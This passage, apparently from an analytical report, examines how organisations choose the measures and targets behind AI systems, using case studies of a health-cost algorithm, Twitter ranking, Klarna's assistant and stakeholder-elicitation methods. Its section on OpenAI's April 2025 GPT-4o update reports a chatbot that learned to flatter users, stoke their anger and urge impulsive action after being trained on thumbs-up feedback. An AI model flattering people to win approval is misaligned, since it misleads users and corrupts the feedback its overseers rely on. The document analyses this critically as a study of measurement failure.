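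Interviews with other data scientists suggest that CarCorp was not unusual. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, spoke to eight data scientists in education and seven in health care in late 2023. Each described a past project, then worked through an invented one. Guerdan and colleagues identify five considerations in choosing a target variable: whether it captures the intended concept, how well a model can predict it, how simple it is, what it costs, and whether it can be used elsewhere.

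The participants were flexible about validity but much stricter about predictive accuracy. One would continue with a project only if the model had at least a 0.7 probability of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, a common measure of accuracy. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. No single figure like this exists for validity, so it is easier for a team to lower its standard for validity without anyone noticing.

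This difference can change what a system is for. One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. When that proved hard to predict, the participant switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the blood measurements already in the data that the model may have learned little beyond the definition of the outcome. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been more careful with a model for use in a clinic.

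The telecom company could make the same switch without holding a meeting. Suppose its data scientists can predict from a transcript whether a request will be closed, but not whether the line will still work a week later. If they insist on 0.7, closure will become the target, and the head of operations, who prefers it, won't have to argue for it.

Another participant gave up a measure that combined several signs of how engaged students were with a learning product, because software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data. The single outcome had the advantage of simplicity, since nobody could easily explain the combined measure. But a team that questions a measure only when its results are unwelcome will end up with measures that confirm what it already believes.

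These data scientists did consider validity, however. One worked with vets to define animal diseases, and revised a definition 20 to 30 times by looking for animals it had misclassified. Another built a model that accurately predicted coeliac disease test results, then noticed that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The clinic wanted to screen all its patients, so the data scientist dropped the project. Accuracy figures from the tested patients would not have revealed this problem.

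### Meetings about what to measure

A company that builds on a ready-made language model may never have to choose a target variable, but it still has to decide what to look for when it evaluates its product. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who do this work. They were researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, in organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most used other companies' models, so they were deployers in the sense used here. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and two members of the research team coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

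Thirteen participants described workshops or informal sessions in which colleagues tried to settle what they were evaluating, and ten said they struggled to agree. One of them worked on AI governance at a company that makes case-management software. She called a meeting to clarify the team's terms and realised that "we were all talking about completely different things". The designers, product managers and technical staff meant the user's experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something else.

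The team eventually chose "groundedness", which is whether an answer is based on the documents the customer has supplied. She said that the product managers understood this criterion best, and that it was the one her colleagues "were rejecting the least". Somebody had proposed measuring relevance, but others thought that was too hard. The team ended the dispute without deciding what a good answer was. At the telecom company, advice to restart the router would be grounded if it came from the manual, even if the fault was in the street cabinet.

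When the scores came in, the same participant asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody replied when she asked whether they would withdraw the product if the scores were bad.

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements, which is the gap in the paper's title. van der Maden and colleagues explain it mainly by noting that much feedback is vague and that such systems have many parts. A poor answer may come from the instructions, the model, its settings or the document search, and engineers can't tell which from a single score. They recommend changing one part at a time and planning the evaluation before building the product. This is sensible advice for finding faults, but an engineer who had traced every bad answer to its cause still couldn't say whether 0.5 was too low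 to launch. That depends on what the company wants from the product and what it would give up to get it. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from lacking a rule for making that trade-off.

A measure can also contain a trade-off rule that nobody has discussed. A participant who worked on content moderation chose the F1 score because it gave colleagues one number that they could understand. The formula is:

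F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a filter that removes harmful posts, precision is the share of removed posts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the filter removes. Suppose one filter has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has these figures the other way round. Both have an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.72. The first misses 40 per cent of the harmful posts. The second misses only 10 per cent, but 40 per cent of the posts it removes are harmless. People who care about free expression and people who care about abuse will probably prefer different filters, but neither group can see this difference from the F1 score alone.

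### Experts who propose and developers who choose

The people who know most about the work often have little say in what the team measures. In the ten interviews mentioned earlier, Chiang and colleagues found that developers or project leads chose which of the experts' requirements to include. They held the interviews before building MultEval, their tool for writing criteria together. They recruited participants through social media, professional networks and university newsletters, and spoke to each for about an hour. Four participants worked in industry and six in universities. Some were developers, some were teaching experts, and several were both.

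Each team usually had somebody with the final say, though that person's profession varied. Many developers wanted to get the system into a satisfactory state before they called in the experts, which added to the imbalance because the product's purpose was largely settled by the time the experts commented on it. One participant found the technical meetings "over my head", while a technical participant complained that business staff kept proposing infeasible solutions.

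The experts also wanted to talk to one another, but their teams did not always make this possible. One wanted to ask colleagues about difficult cases. Two others wanted time to think alone before a group discussion. This fits the advice from the experiments on criteria, where experts wrote a first list before they saw any outputs.

Chiang and colleagues conclude that aligning an AI system also involves aligning people, and that people must agree with one another before they can align the system effectively. The interviews support the first claim. When an expert knows what a good answer looks like but only a developer can change the system, a misunderstanding between them ends up in the product.

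The second half goes further than the evidence. Chiang and colleagues did not compare teams that agreed beforehand with teams that did not. The telecom managers could both accept version A once the engineers had reduced its wrong promises enough, without agreeing on a single weight. Agreement may also be worth little if it comes too easily, as it did at CarCorp, where nobody seems to have objected to the cut-off of 500. People need to agree on a decision, or on who will make it, and to know what they have disagreed about, but they don't need to have the same values.

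### How people who build agents justify their choices

When Roberts and Zarrin (2025) asked people in the industry about moral dilemmas for *From Values to Frameworks*, values came up surprisingly rarely. They held 30-minute interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They wanted to know the reasons behind rankings like those in an earlier survey by Jakesch and colleagues (2022), which asked people to rank 12 values. In that survey, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness, inclusiveness and dignity first, while the American public emphasised safety, privacy and performance.

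Interviewers presented three invented cases, each of which became more serious as the interview went on. In one, a company tells a sales agent to make as many sales as possible each quarter. The agent does so with pushy but legal tactics, complaints multiply, and customers leave. In another, an agent assigns jobs to field workers and turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children. Employers use its recommendations to decide bonuses and promotions. In the third, an agent that buys supplies takes carbon emissions into account without the customer's knowledge, which causes delays and higher costs.

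Most participants very rarely referred to the 12 values. Roberts and Zarrin sorted their reasons into three groups:

- Customer-centric reasons appealed to the law, to business results and to the customer's right to decide. A software engineer who compared agents to ordinary office software asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
- Design-centric reasons appealed to safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision or letting the agent adapt to feedback.
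- Ethics-centric reasons appealed to right and wrong or to the good of society. A product manager said that "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong".

Most interviewees favoured one kind of reason throughout. The product manager, for example, gave ethical reasons in eight of the ten parts of the interview. Technical staff tended to give design reasons, while product and project staff were divided between customer and ethical reasons. The study did not produce a new ranking of values, so it can't confirm or correct the earlier survey.

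The groups are also less distinct than they seem. Human autonomy and transparency are among the 12 values, yet Roberts and Zarrin count appeals to the customer's autonomy as customer-centric and appeals to transparency as design-centric. The participants may have been talking about values in the language of their jobs. Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that some answers could fit several groups, and they report no check of whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. They quote one engineering manager as an example of design-centric reasoning and later describe the same person as customer-focused.

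The study is still useful to a deployer because it shows how two companies can each assume the other is responsible. Suppose the telecom company buys a scheduling agent for its technicians. A developer who reasons like the software engineer will leave the question of fair schedules to the telecom company, which may assume that a professional product already handles fairness. If neither company raises the question, the agent will optimise travel times, and technicians with small children will lose their bonuses.

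### Who speaks, who decides and what gets dropped

In all these projects, the people who had a say were mostly those who built or sold the system. *Trust in Data Science* (2020), by Passi and Steven Jackson, emphasises that project managers, product designers and business analysts are as much a part of corporate data science as data scientists are. At CarCorp, this wider group still did not include the dealers, whose wishes the business team had to guess, or the applicants.

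In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, 17 of the 19 participants collected feedback from users, but usually about a product that already existed. Such feedback can still correct the builders' assumptions. One team watched a user who was delighted by what the technical staff considered a bug. Another team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. If she had only pressed a thumbs-down button, the team would have learned only that she was dissatisfied. None of these users had a chance to say whether the product should pursue a different aim.

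The studies may understate how much users and customers said, because the researchers mostly interviewed practitioners. A dealer, for example, might have remembered telling CarCorp exactly what a good lead was.

The studies differ more on who decides. Chiang and colleagues describe teams in which one person had the final say, whereas at CarCorp the objective changed through a series of suggestions, each from someone trying to solve a practical problem. In the team that chose groundedness, the least unpopular option won. Influence also depended on skills and money. The participant from that team thought the people who communicate well win in the end, and a designer at a car company said early tests with users mattered only as far as they helped a project compete for funding. An expert who disagrees with a project lead knows whom to persuade, but when an objective has shifted through many small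 suggestions, a critic may find that nobody remembers deciding on it.

Nobody had argued against the objectives that disappeared. CarCorp lacked the data to learn what individual dealers wanted, heart disease was hard to predict, relevance was hard to measure, and developers left out requirements that they thought a language model could not meet. These were often good reasons, since a company can't train a model on data it doesn't have, but an objective is no less important because it is hard to measure.

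A deployer could keep a short record of its substitutions, listing the original objective, the substitute, the reason for the change, and the condition for changing back. CarCorp's record might have read "credit scores instead of dealers' decisions, until enough dealers share their approvals". One participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues was building a collection of such decisions so that later teams would not have to start again, but only six of the 19 participants described documenting their methods. Keeping such a record would take little effort, though none of these studies tested whether it improves a system.

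### How far the interviews can be trusted

Small samples like these can show that something happens and how, but not how often. Thirteen of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 participants is 68 per cent, but even with random sampling, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 46 and 85 per cent. The researchers instead recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and acknowledge that this probably attracted people already interested in evaluation. Teams that never discuss what they are measuring, or that have given up on formal evaluation, are therefore likely to be missing, and agreement on objectives may be rarer in practice than the interviews suggest.

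Guerdan and colleagues also recruited from their own professional networks, and five people in the study by Chiang and colleagues came from a single project. The members of each group may share habits that are less common elsewhere. Only Passi and Barocas watched the work as it happened. The other studies relied on what people remembered or said they would do in a hypothetical case, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, a salesperson who condemns pushy tactics in an interview may tolerate them at the end of a bad quarter.

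The largest gap in these studies is that none compares teams that examined their objectives early with teams that did not, or measures which served their customers better. CarCorp's project never reached its customers, so it provides no evidence of how a mistaken target affects people once a system is in use.

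## Deployed systems whose target differed from their purpose

Unlike CarCorp, some companies have deployed systems with questionable targets. Four of these systems did well on their own measures, but researchers or the companies themselves later found that this wasn't enough. Nobody seems to have noticed that the target of an American health-care algorithm differed from its purpose. Many people knew about a conflict in how Twitter ranked posts, but nobody had settled it. OpenAI and the payments company Klarna later criticised their own choices.

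### Medical costs in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many of these organisations use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest.

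The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Its target variable was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Choosing cost was defensible, because sick people generally cost more, insurers record costs reliably, and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs, so its test couldn't detect a difference between cost and illness.

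Obermeyer and colleagues could detect it because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They asked whether the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs in the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients had more chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes,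 high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when insured, and that discrimination and distrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same cost as a White patient, and predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this.

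The telecom company could make a similar mistake by counting a fault as fixed if the customer doesn't call again within a week. Customers who struggle with the company's language may give up sooner than others, so they would appear equally well served even though more of their lines were still dead.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. But they measured illness in the year that the algorithm was meant to predict, using data that no algorithm could have had in advance. The figure therefore measures the size of the bias, and a hospital shouldn't expect a better target to produce the same change.

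A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
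| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so accuracy alone would hardly have shown that one target was wrong. But the proportion of Black patients among those selected was almost twice as high for the model trained on illness as for the cost model. The patients selected by the illness model also accounted for less of the total spending, which might matter to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money. The hospital has to decide what the programme is for before it can call any of these targets correct.

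Doctors did little to compensate for the flawed target. The hospital asked them to consider enrolling any patient who scored above the 55th percentile, and gave them further information from the patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance. Selecting those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2 per cent. A company that relies on staff to catch the errors of a system with the wrong target should check whether they do.

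The hospital used the score, but the manufacturer had chosen the target and had to decide on the remedy. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers then began working on a better version, which they hoped to include in a later release, but the paper does not report a change in patients' care.

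A classroom exercise suggests why such an error can go unnoticed. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) describe how 37 students with some training in machine learning heard a lecture on how design choices cause harm, then analysed a system in small groups. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students wanted to predict who *should* receive an organ and others who *would*. Another group blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities on its having only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused it. The students had only half an hour, and professionals with more time may do better. But Black and colleagues also surveyed fairness research and found that it concentrates on statistical modelling and neglects the choice of problem, so professionals would find little guidance in it on that choice.

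### What people react to and what they say they want

Social media companies have known for years that the engagement they optimise for can conflict with what users want to see. Ranking posts by engagement treats a reply or a long look as a sign that somebody wants more of the same. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying and lingering on a post for two minutes. The company's experiments showed that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than when they saw the newest posts first, so it worked by the company's usual measure. Critics objected that people also react to things they would rather not see.

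Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this objection by asking users. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, how it made them feel and, if it was political, what they thought of its author's political side. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis.

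Overall, participants liked the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the ranking chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and participants felt worse about those opponents after reading them.

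The study found a gap between engagement and stated preference only in politics, and even there it was small, so it does not show that people disliked their timelines in general. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the comparison is better than most earlier ones because it holds constant whom people follow. If a user follows only angry accounts, both sets of tweets will be angry, so any difference between them reflects the ranking.

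Milli and colleagues simulated an obvious remedy, ranking tweets by what people say they want. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person rated highest. The resulting timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than those the existing ranking produced. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

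Stated preference is therefore not a neutral standard for correcting engagement. It records what the reader wants but leaves out other people the content affects, such as the members of a group that a tweet insults. A platform that ranked posts by survey answers instead of clicks might make its users calmer while showing them less of what their opponents think. The telecom company would face a milder version of this problem if it ranked replies by customers' ratings alone, because customers might favour assistants that promise next-day appointments even if the technicians couldn't keep up.

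The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement ranking had selected half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to show. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that ranked the less hostile tweet higher when a person had rated two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. It's an attractive compromise, but the tie-breaking rule came from the researchers rather than the participants, and a platform that adopted it would be deciding that hostility is bad for its users or for society.

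Only Twitter could change the ranking. Users could switch to the newest tweets instead, but they couldn't ask for, say, fewer angry political tweets. Milli and colleagues explain that platforms still rely on engagement largely because they rarely observe stated preferences, whereas every visit produces engagement data. The audit covered two weeks, so it can't show whether Twitter changed anything in response to the findings.

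### Users' approval as a reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The purpose, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was to make the chatbot's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and a few days later published an account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

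OpenAI trains such a model by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and each has a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

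A small change in the weights given to the two signals can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.06 higher overall (0.16 − 0.10). If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply scores 0.01 higher (0.15 − 0.14), and training makes flattery more likely.

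This is the closest of the four cases to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the buttons are useful for monitoring a chatbot. But a model trained to earn approval can also earn it by flattering people, and the more it does so, the less reliable approval becomes as a measure of the quality of its answers.

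The health-care algorithm failed for a different reason. Costs had understated Black patients' illnesses before anybody used them as a target, so the hospital could have found the problem in its existing records. A Goodhart effect appears only once a system or its users adapt to the measure. Before launch, the telecom company could check in its past records whether closed requests had been solved. It would have to repeat the check after launch, because an assistant rewarded for closures may find new ways to close requests without solving them.

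OpenAI's tests did not reveal the flattery. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it. The results of such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the answers were better.

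Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The evaluations and A/B tests were favourable, and OpenAI decided to launch. OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call", and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks its biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of those results.

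The episode has elements of all three kinds of failure. OpenAI did not foresee that the changes would combine badly, which resembles the unnoticed error in health care. It had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without making it part of the release process. But OpenAI made a deliberate decision knowing the testers' doubts, so the episode fits best among the choices later regretted.

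OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, changed the system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, and started restoring the earlier model on the Monday. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, in which it calls its diagnosis an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change in the release contributed to the sycophancy. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but OpenAI has not shown that it was the main one.

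### Cost at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, resembles the telecom company more closely because it used a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in its own business. When Klarna announced the assistant's first results in February 2024, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised better service for customers, more interesting work for employees and higher returns for investors (Fortune, 2024). He did not explain what would happen if these aims conflicted.

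In an announcement published by FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and problems took less than two minutes to resolve instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its annual profit by $40 million. These are all the company's own figures. The fall in repeat inquiries may mean that the assistant solved more problems, as Klarna believes, or that more customers gave up.

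In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the work, and that this had lowered quality (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, and Klarna was testing a scheme that lets staff log in from home when they want to work. Only two such agents had started.

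It is unclear from this remark whether the assistant had failed, though many people read it as an admission that it had. Klarna had also outsourced much of its human customer service to save money, and the new staff were eventually meant to replace the few thousand outsourced agents. The lower quality may have come from the assistant, the outsourced call centres or both. Siemiatkowski gave no measure of quality, so his criticism is a company claim, like the figures from 2024. It is good evidence of how he came to see the decision, but we can learn little from it about what customers experienced.

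Siemiatkowski also didn't give up on AI, and later that month he clarified his comments about its role (March, 2025, *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). In an interview for Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*, he predicted that speaking to a person would become "a VIP thing" for which customers may pay extra. That is hard to reconcile with a promise that every customer can reach a person, unless the company means to offer two levels of service. It would then have to decide which problems entitle a customer to the better one.

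Klarna claimed in CXM (2025) that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. In early 2026, Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030. He expected the surviving jobs to be those of people who deal with retailers and business partners, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reported that Klarna had resumed recruiting customer-service staff for complex cases, though its account of the reasons mostly repeats the Bloomberg interview.

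Klarna therefore seems to have added some human service while continuing to expand the assistant. It does not appear to have published a new rule for weighing quality against cost. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) states that it measures progress in "transaction margin dollars", roughly what remains of revenue after the direct costs of transactions. A company that reports this figure to investors can still judge its customer service by other standards, but a customer service manager could not use the figure to choose between a cheaper reply and a better one.

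### What a list of failures leaves out

We know about these four cases because something went wrong and somebody had a reason to publish it. Companies whose targets served their purposes well rarely write about it, so the cases can't show how often a proxy misleads its users. IBTimes UK cites a CNBC report that about half of the companies that replaced employees with AI later went through a costly reversal. Even if that figure is right, it concerns staffing, and a company can rehire people for reasons unrelated to a badly chosen target.

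The selection of cases may also omit failures that nobody detected. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had unusually good access to a commercial algorithm and its patients' records. If a system's owner keeps no data on the real objective, its target can be just as wrong without anyone finding out.

The testers' doubts look like a clearer warning now that OpenAI has withdrawn the update than they were at the time. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and it didn't report in its account how often testers had doubts about a release that turned out well. Suppose testers were uneasy about 6 updates out of 20, and one of those 6 failed. Blocking every update they disliked would have prevented one failure and stopped five good updates. That could still be worthwhile if a failure does enough harm, but the company has to make that trade-off before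 it knows which update will fail. The newsletter Interconnects makes the related point that testers can easily convince themselves that a model is good or bad.

The four cases also differ in how well they support the claim that another target would have been better. The health-care study compared several targets on the same patients, so it is strong evidence about which patients each target would have selected, but not about whose health would have improved. In the Twitter audit, people rated the timelines being compared but did not use them over a period of weeks. OpenAI and Klarna offered explanations afterwards but did not show what would have happened under a different target.

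None of the four organisations tested whether asking stakeholders beforehand would have prevented the problem. A panel of patients and doctors might well have questioned the use of costs. But OpenAI's experience shows that stating an objective isn't enough, because it launched the update even though its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

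## Trials of procedures for eliciting and reconciling objectives

A company that wants to question its system's objective before launch needs a way to ask people what they want and reconcile conflicting answers. Decision analysts, consultants and computer scientists have proposed several procedures, and some have tried theirs with real stakeholders. These trials mostly measured whether people agreed with one another or felt fairly represented. None followed a finished system to see whether it served people better.

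### Asking why each wish matters

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people tend to start with the available options and consider their values only when they have to choose. He recommended starting with the values. A team could apply his method in five steps:

1. Everyone writes down what they want from the decision before anybody discusses options.
2. For each wish, somebody asks why it matters, then asks the same about the answer.
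3. The team separates means, which matter because they lead to something else, from ends, which matter in themselves for this decision.
4. It arranges the ends from broad to specific and chooses a measure for each specific one.
5. It looks for options that would serve the ends, including some that nobody has proposed yet.

The telecom company's head of operations might say that the support assistant should close requests without staff because this saves staff time, which cuts costs and lets the call centre help customers with urgent faults sooner. Closing requests is therefore a means, and it serves neither end if the customer phones again the next morning. The compliance officer may have two reasons for avoiding wrong promises. One is that customers should not be misled about money, and being honest with them is an end. The other is that the regulator may fine the company, which is another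 cost.

Separating means from ends also helps avoid double counting. Including both "requests closed" and "cost per conversation" in the additive model means counting the saved staff time twice, so closure may get more weight than anyone intended. The exercise can also lead to better options. After the managers write down "the customer's line works", somebody might suggest giving the assistant access to the technicians' calendar, which nobody would have thought of while comparing closure rates.

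The questions have to stop somewhere, because almost every answer eventually leads to profit or human happiness. It is sensible to stop at the last reason the decision can noticeably affect. A support assistant can affect whether lines get repaired, but it will hardly change how happy customers are with their lives. People may still arrive at different ends, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

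### Eleven stakeholders and 691 energy plans

In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) used this approach for a much larger decision than the choice of a support assistant. They asked how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany should supply its campus with energy without greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. The university has 37,600 students and uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households.

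The researchers first interviewed 16 people individually, including managers, students, staff representatives, energy suppliers and a climate campaigner. Each person brainstormed objectives and then looked at a list from earlier studies, which the researchers revised as the interviews went on. This produced 11 objectives under five headings: economic performance, environmental sustainability, security of supply, feasibility, and quality of stay on campus. Each objective had a measure. For example, disruption on campus was measured by the number of truck deliveries a year.

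Software then generated 691 technically feasible plans costing up to 30 per cent more than the cheapest one. For most objectives, it searched for plans that relied heavily on the technologies that most raised or lowered the measure of that objective, so the options reflected what the stakeholders had said they cared about. For four objectives, this produced a clearly wider range of results than the usual method of varying one technology at a time.

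Twelve of the 16 people took part in a second round of interviews. The other four did not, mostly for lack of time. Two of the twelve answered jointly, which left 11 sets of preferences. Neither of the two energy suppliers took part. The researchers used swing weighting to obtain the weights. For the most important objectives, they also asked which level was halfway in value between the worst and the best. Most people cared more about an improvement to a poor result than about the same improvement to a good one.

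Most stakeholders gave economic performance the highest weight and quality of stay on campus the lowest, but the weights on economic performance, environmental sustainability and security of supply varied considerably. One person gave energy diversity a weight of zero because more kinds of technology would require more staff. Another gave it a low weight because diverse energy sources are not enough without diverse suppliers. Both treated diversity as a means, so the team could have gone back and asked them what it was supposed to achieve.

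A third person declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long experience in the field made it hard to give a general preference based on the chosen measures. Bergup and colleagues later describe this person as giving the environment a relatively low weight, but the refusal doesn't show that the person cared little about it. A company that collects weights should record when someone refuses to give one, and test whether the result depends on the weight it fills in.

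The stakeholders also largely rejected the trade-offs that an additive model implied. The researchers described imaginary plans that did well on some objectives and badly on others, and asked whether these plans were as good overall as more balanced ones. Most stakeholders thought a gain on one objective could make up for a very poor result on another only to a limited degree, so the researchers replaced the additive model with a formula of the same form as Foster and Rawski's.

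They set its exponent, here called γ, at 0.2 instead of 1, which penalises uneven results, and checked how other values would affect the rankings. The value is a rough estimate from a few answers, but the choice of γ can decide which version launches. In the telecom example, version A has a scaled score of 1 for closure and 0.2 for wrong promises. Suppose a new version scores 0.5 on both, and the criteria have equal weight. Under the additive model, where γ is 1, A wins by 0.60 to 0.50. With γ at 0.2, A's total falls to 0.48 and the new version wins. A company that asks its managers only for weights will miss how much they mind uneven results.

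No plan was among the best 10 per cent for all 11 stakeholders, and the cheapest plan was among the best 10 per cent for only three. But every stakeholder's best plans all ran both a deep geothermal plant and the recovery of waste heat from the data centre at full capacity. People who disagree about whole options may therefore still agree about parts of them. The telecom managers might all want the assistant to have access to the technicians' calendar while still arguing about refunds.

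Stakeholders with similar rankings did not always come from the same institutional group. If this also holds in companies, inviting one person per department may miss some views. But eleven people are too few to establish such a pattern.

The procedure could not use everything people said because, as at CarCorp, the team was limited by what it could calculate. Several stakeholders considered technical reliability important, but the energy model couldn't represent it. Others suggested heat storage or waste heat from a nearby wastewater plant, but the researchers lacked the data to include either. The researchers recommend a joint workshop to discuss the remaining conflicts, and they report no decision by the university. The study therefore shows that the method can locate disagreements, but not that it can resolve them.

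### One expert who decides

Two rounds of interviews with 16 people are a lot of work for a support assistant. Hamel Husain, a consultant who says he has helped over 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends a much quicker method in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev). The company finds the person whose judgement matters most for the product, such as the customer service director for a support chatbot. It then collects conversations that cover different features, situations and types of user.

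The expert reads each conversation and marks it pass or fail, depending on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome. The expert also explains each mark in enough detail for a new employee to understand. The team fixes the obvious faults, puts some of the explanations into an LLM judge's instructions, and adjusts the judge until it agrees with the expert often enough. The team repeats the process after major changes to the product.

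Husain argues that people will always have different opinions and that a company can't satisfy everyone. A single expert makes the standard more consistent and is more likely to approve of a product they helped to shape. He rejects dashboards of scores from 1 to 5, because nobody knows what to do about a 3. Giving a pass or fail with a reason makes experts put into words expectations they may not have been able to state in advance, which fits the experiments on criteria drift.

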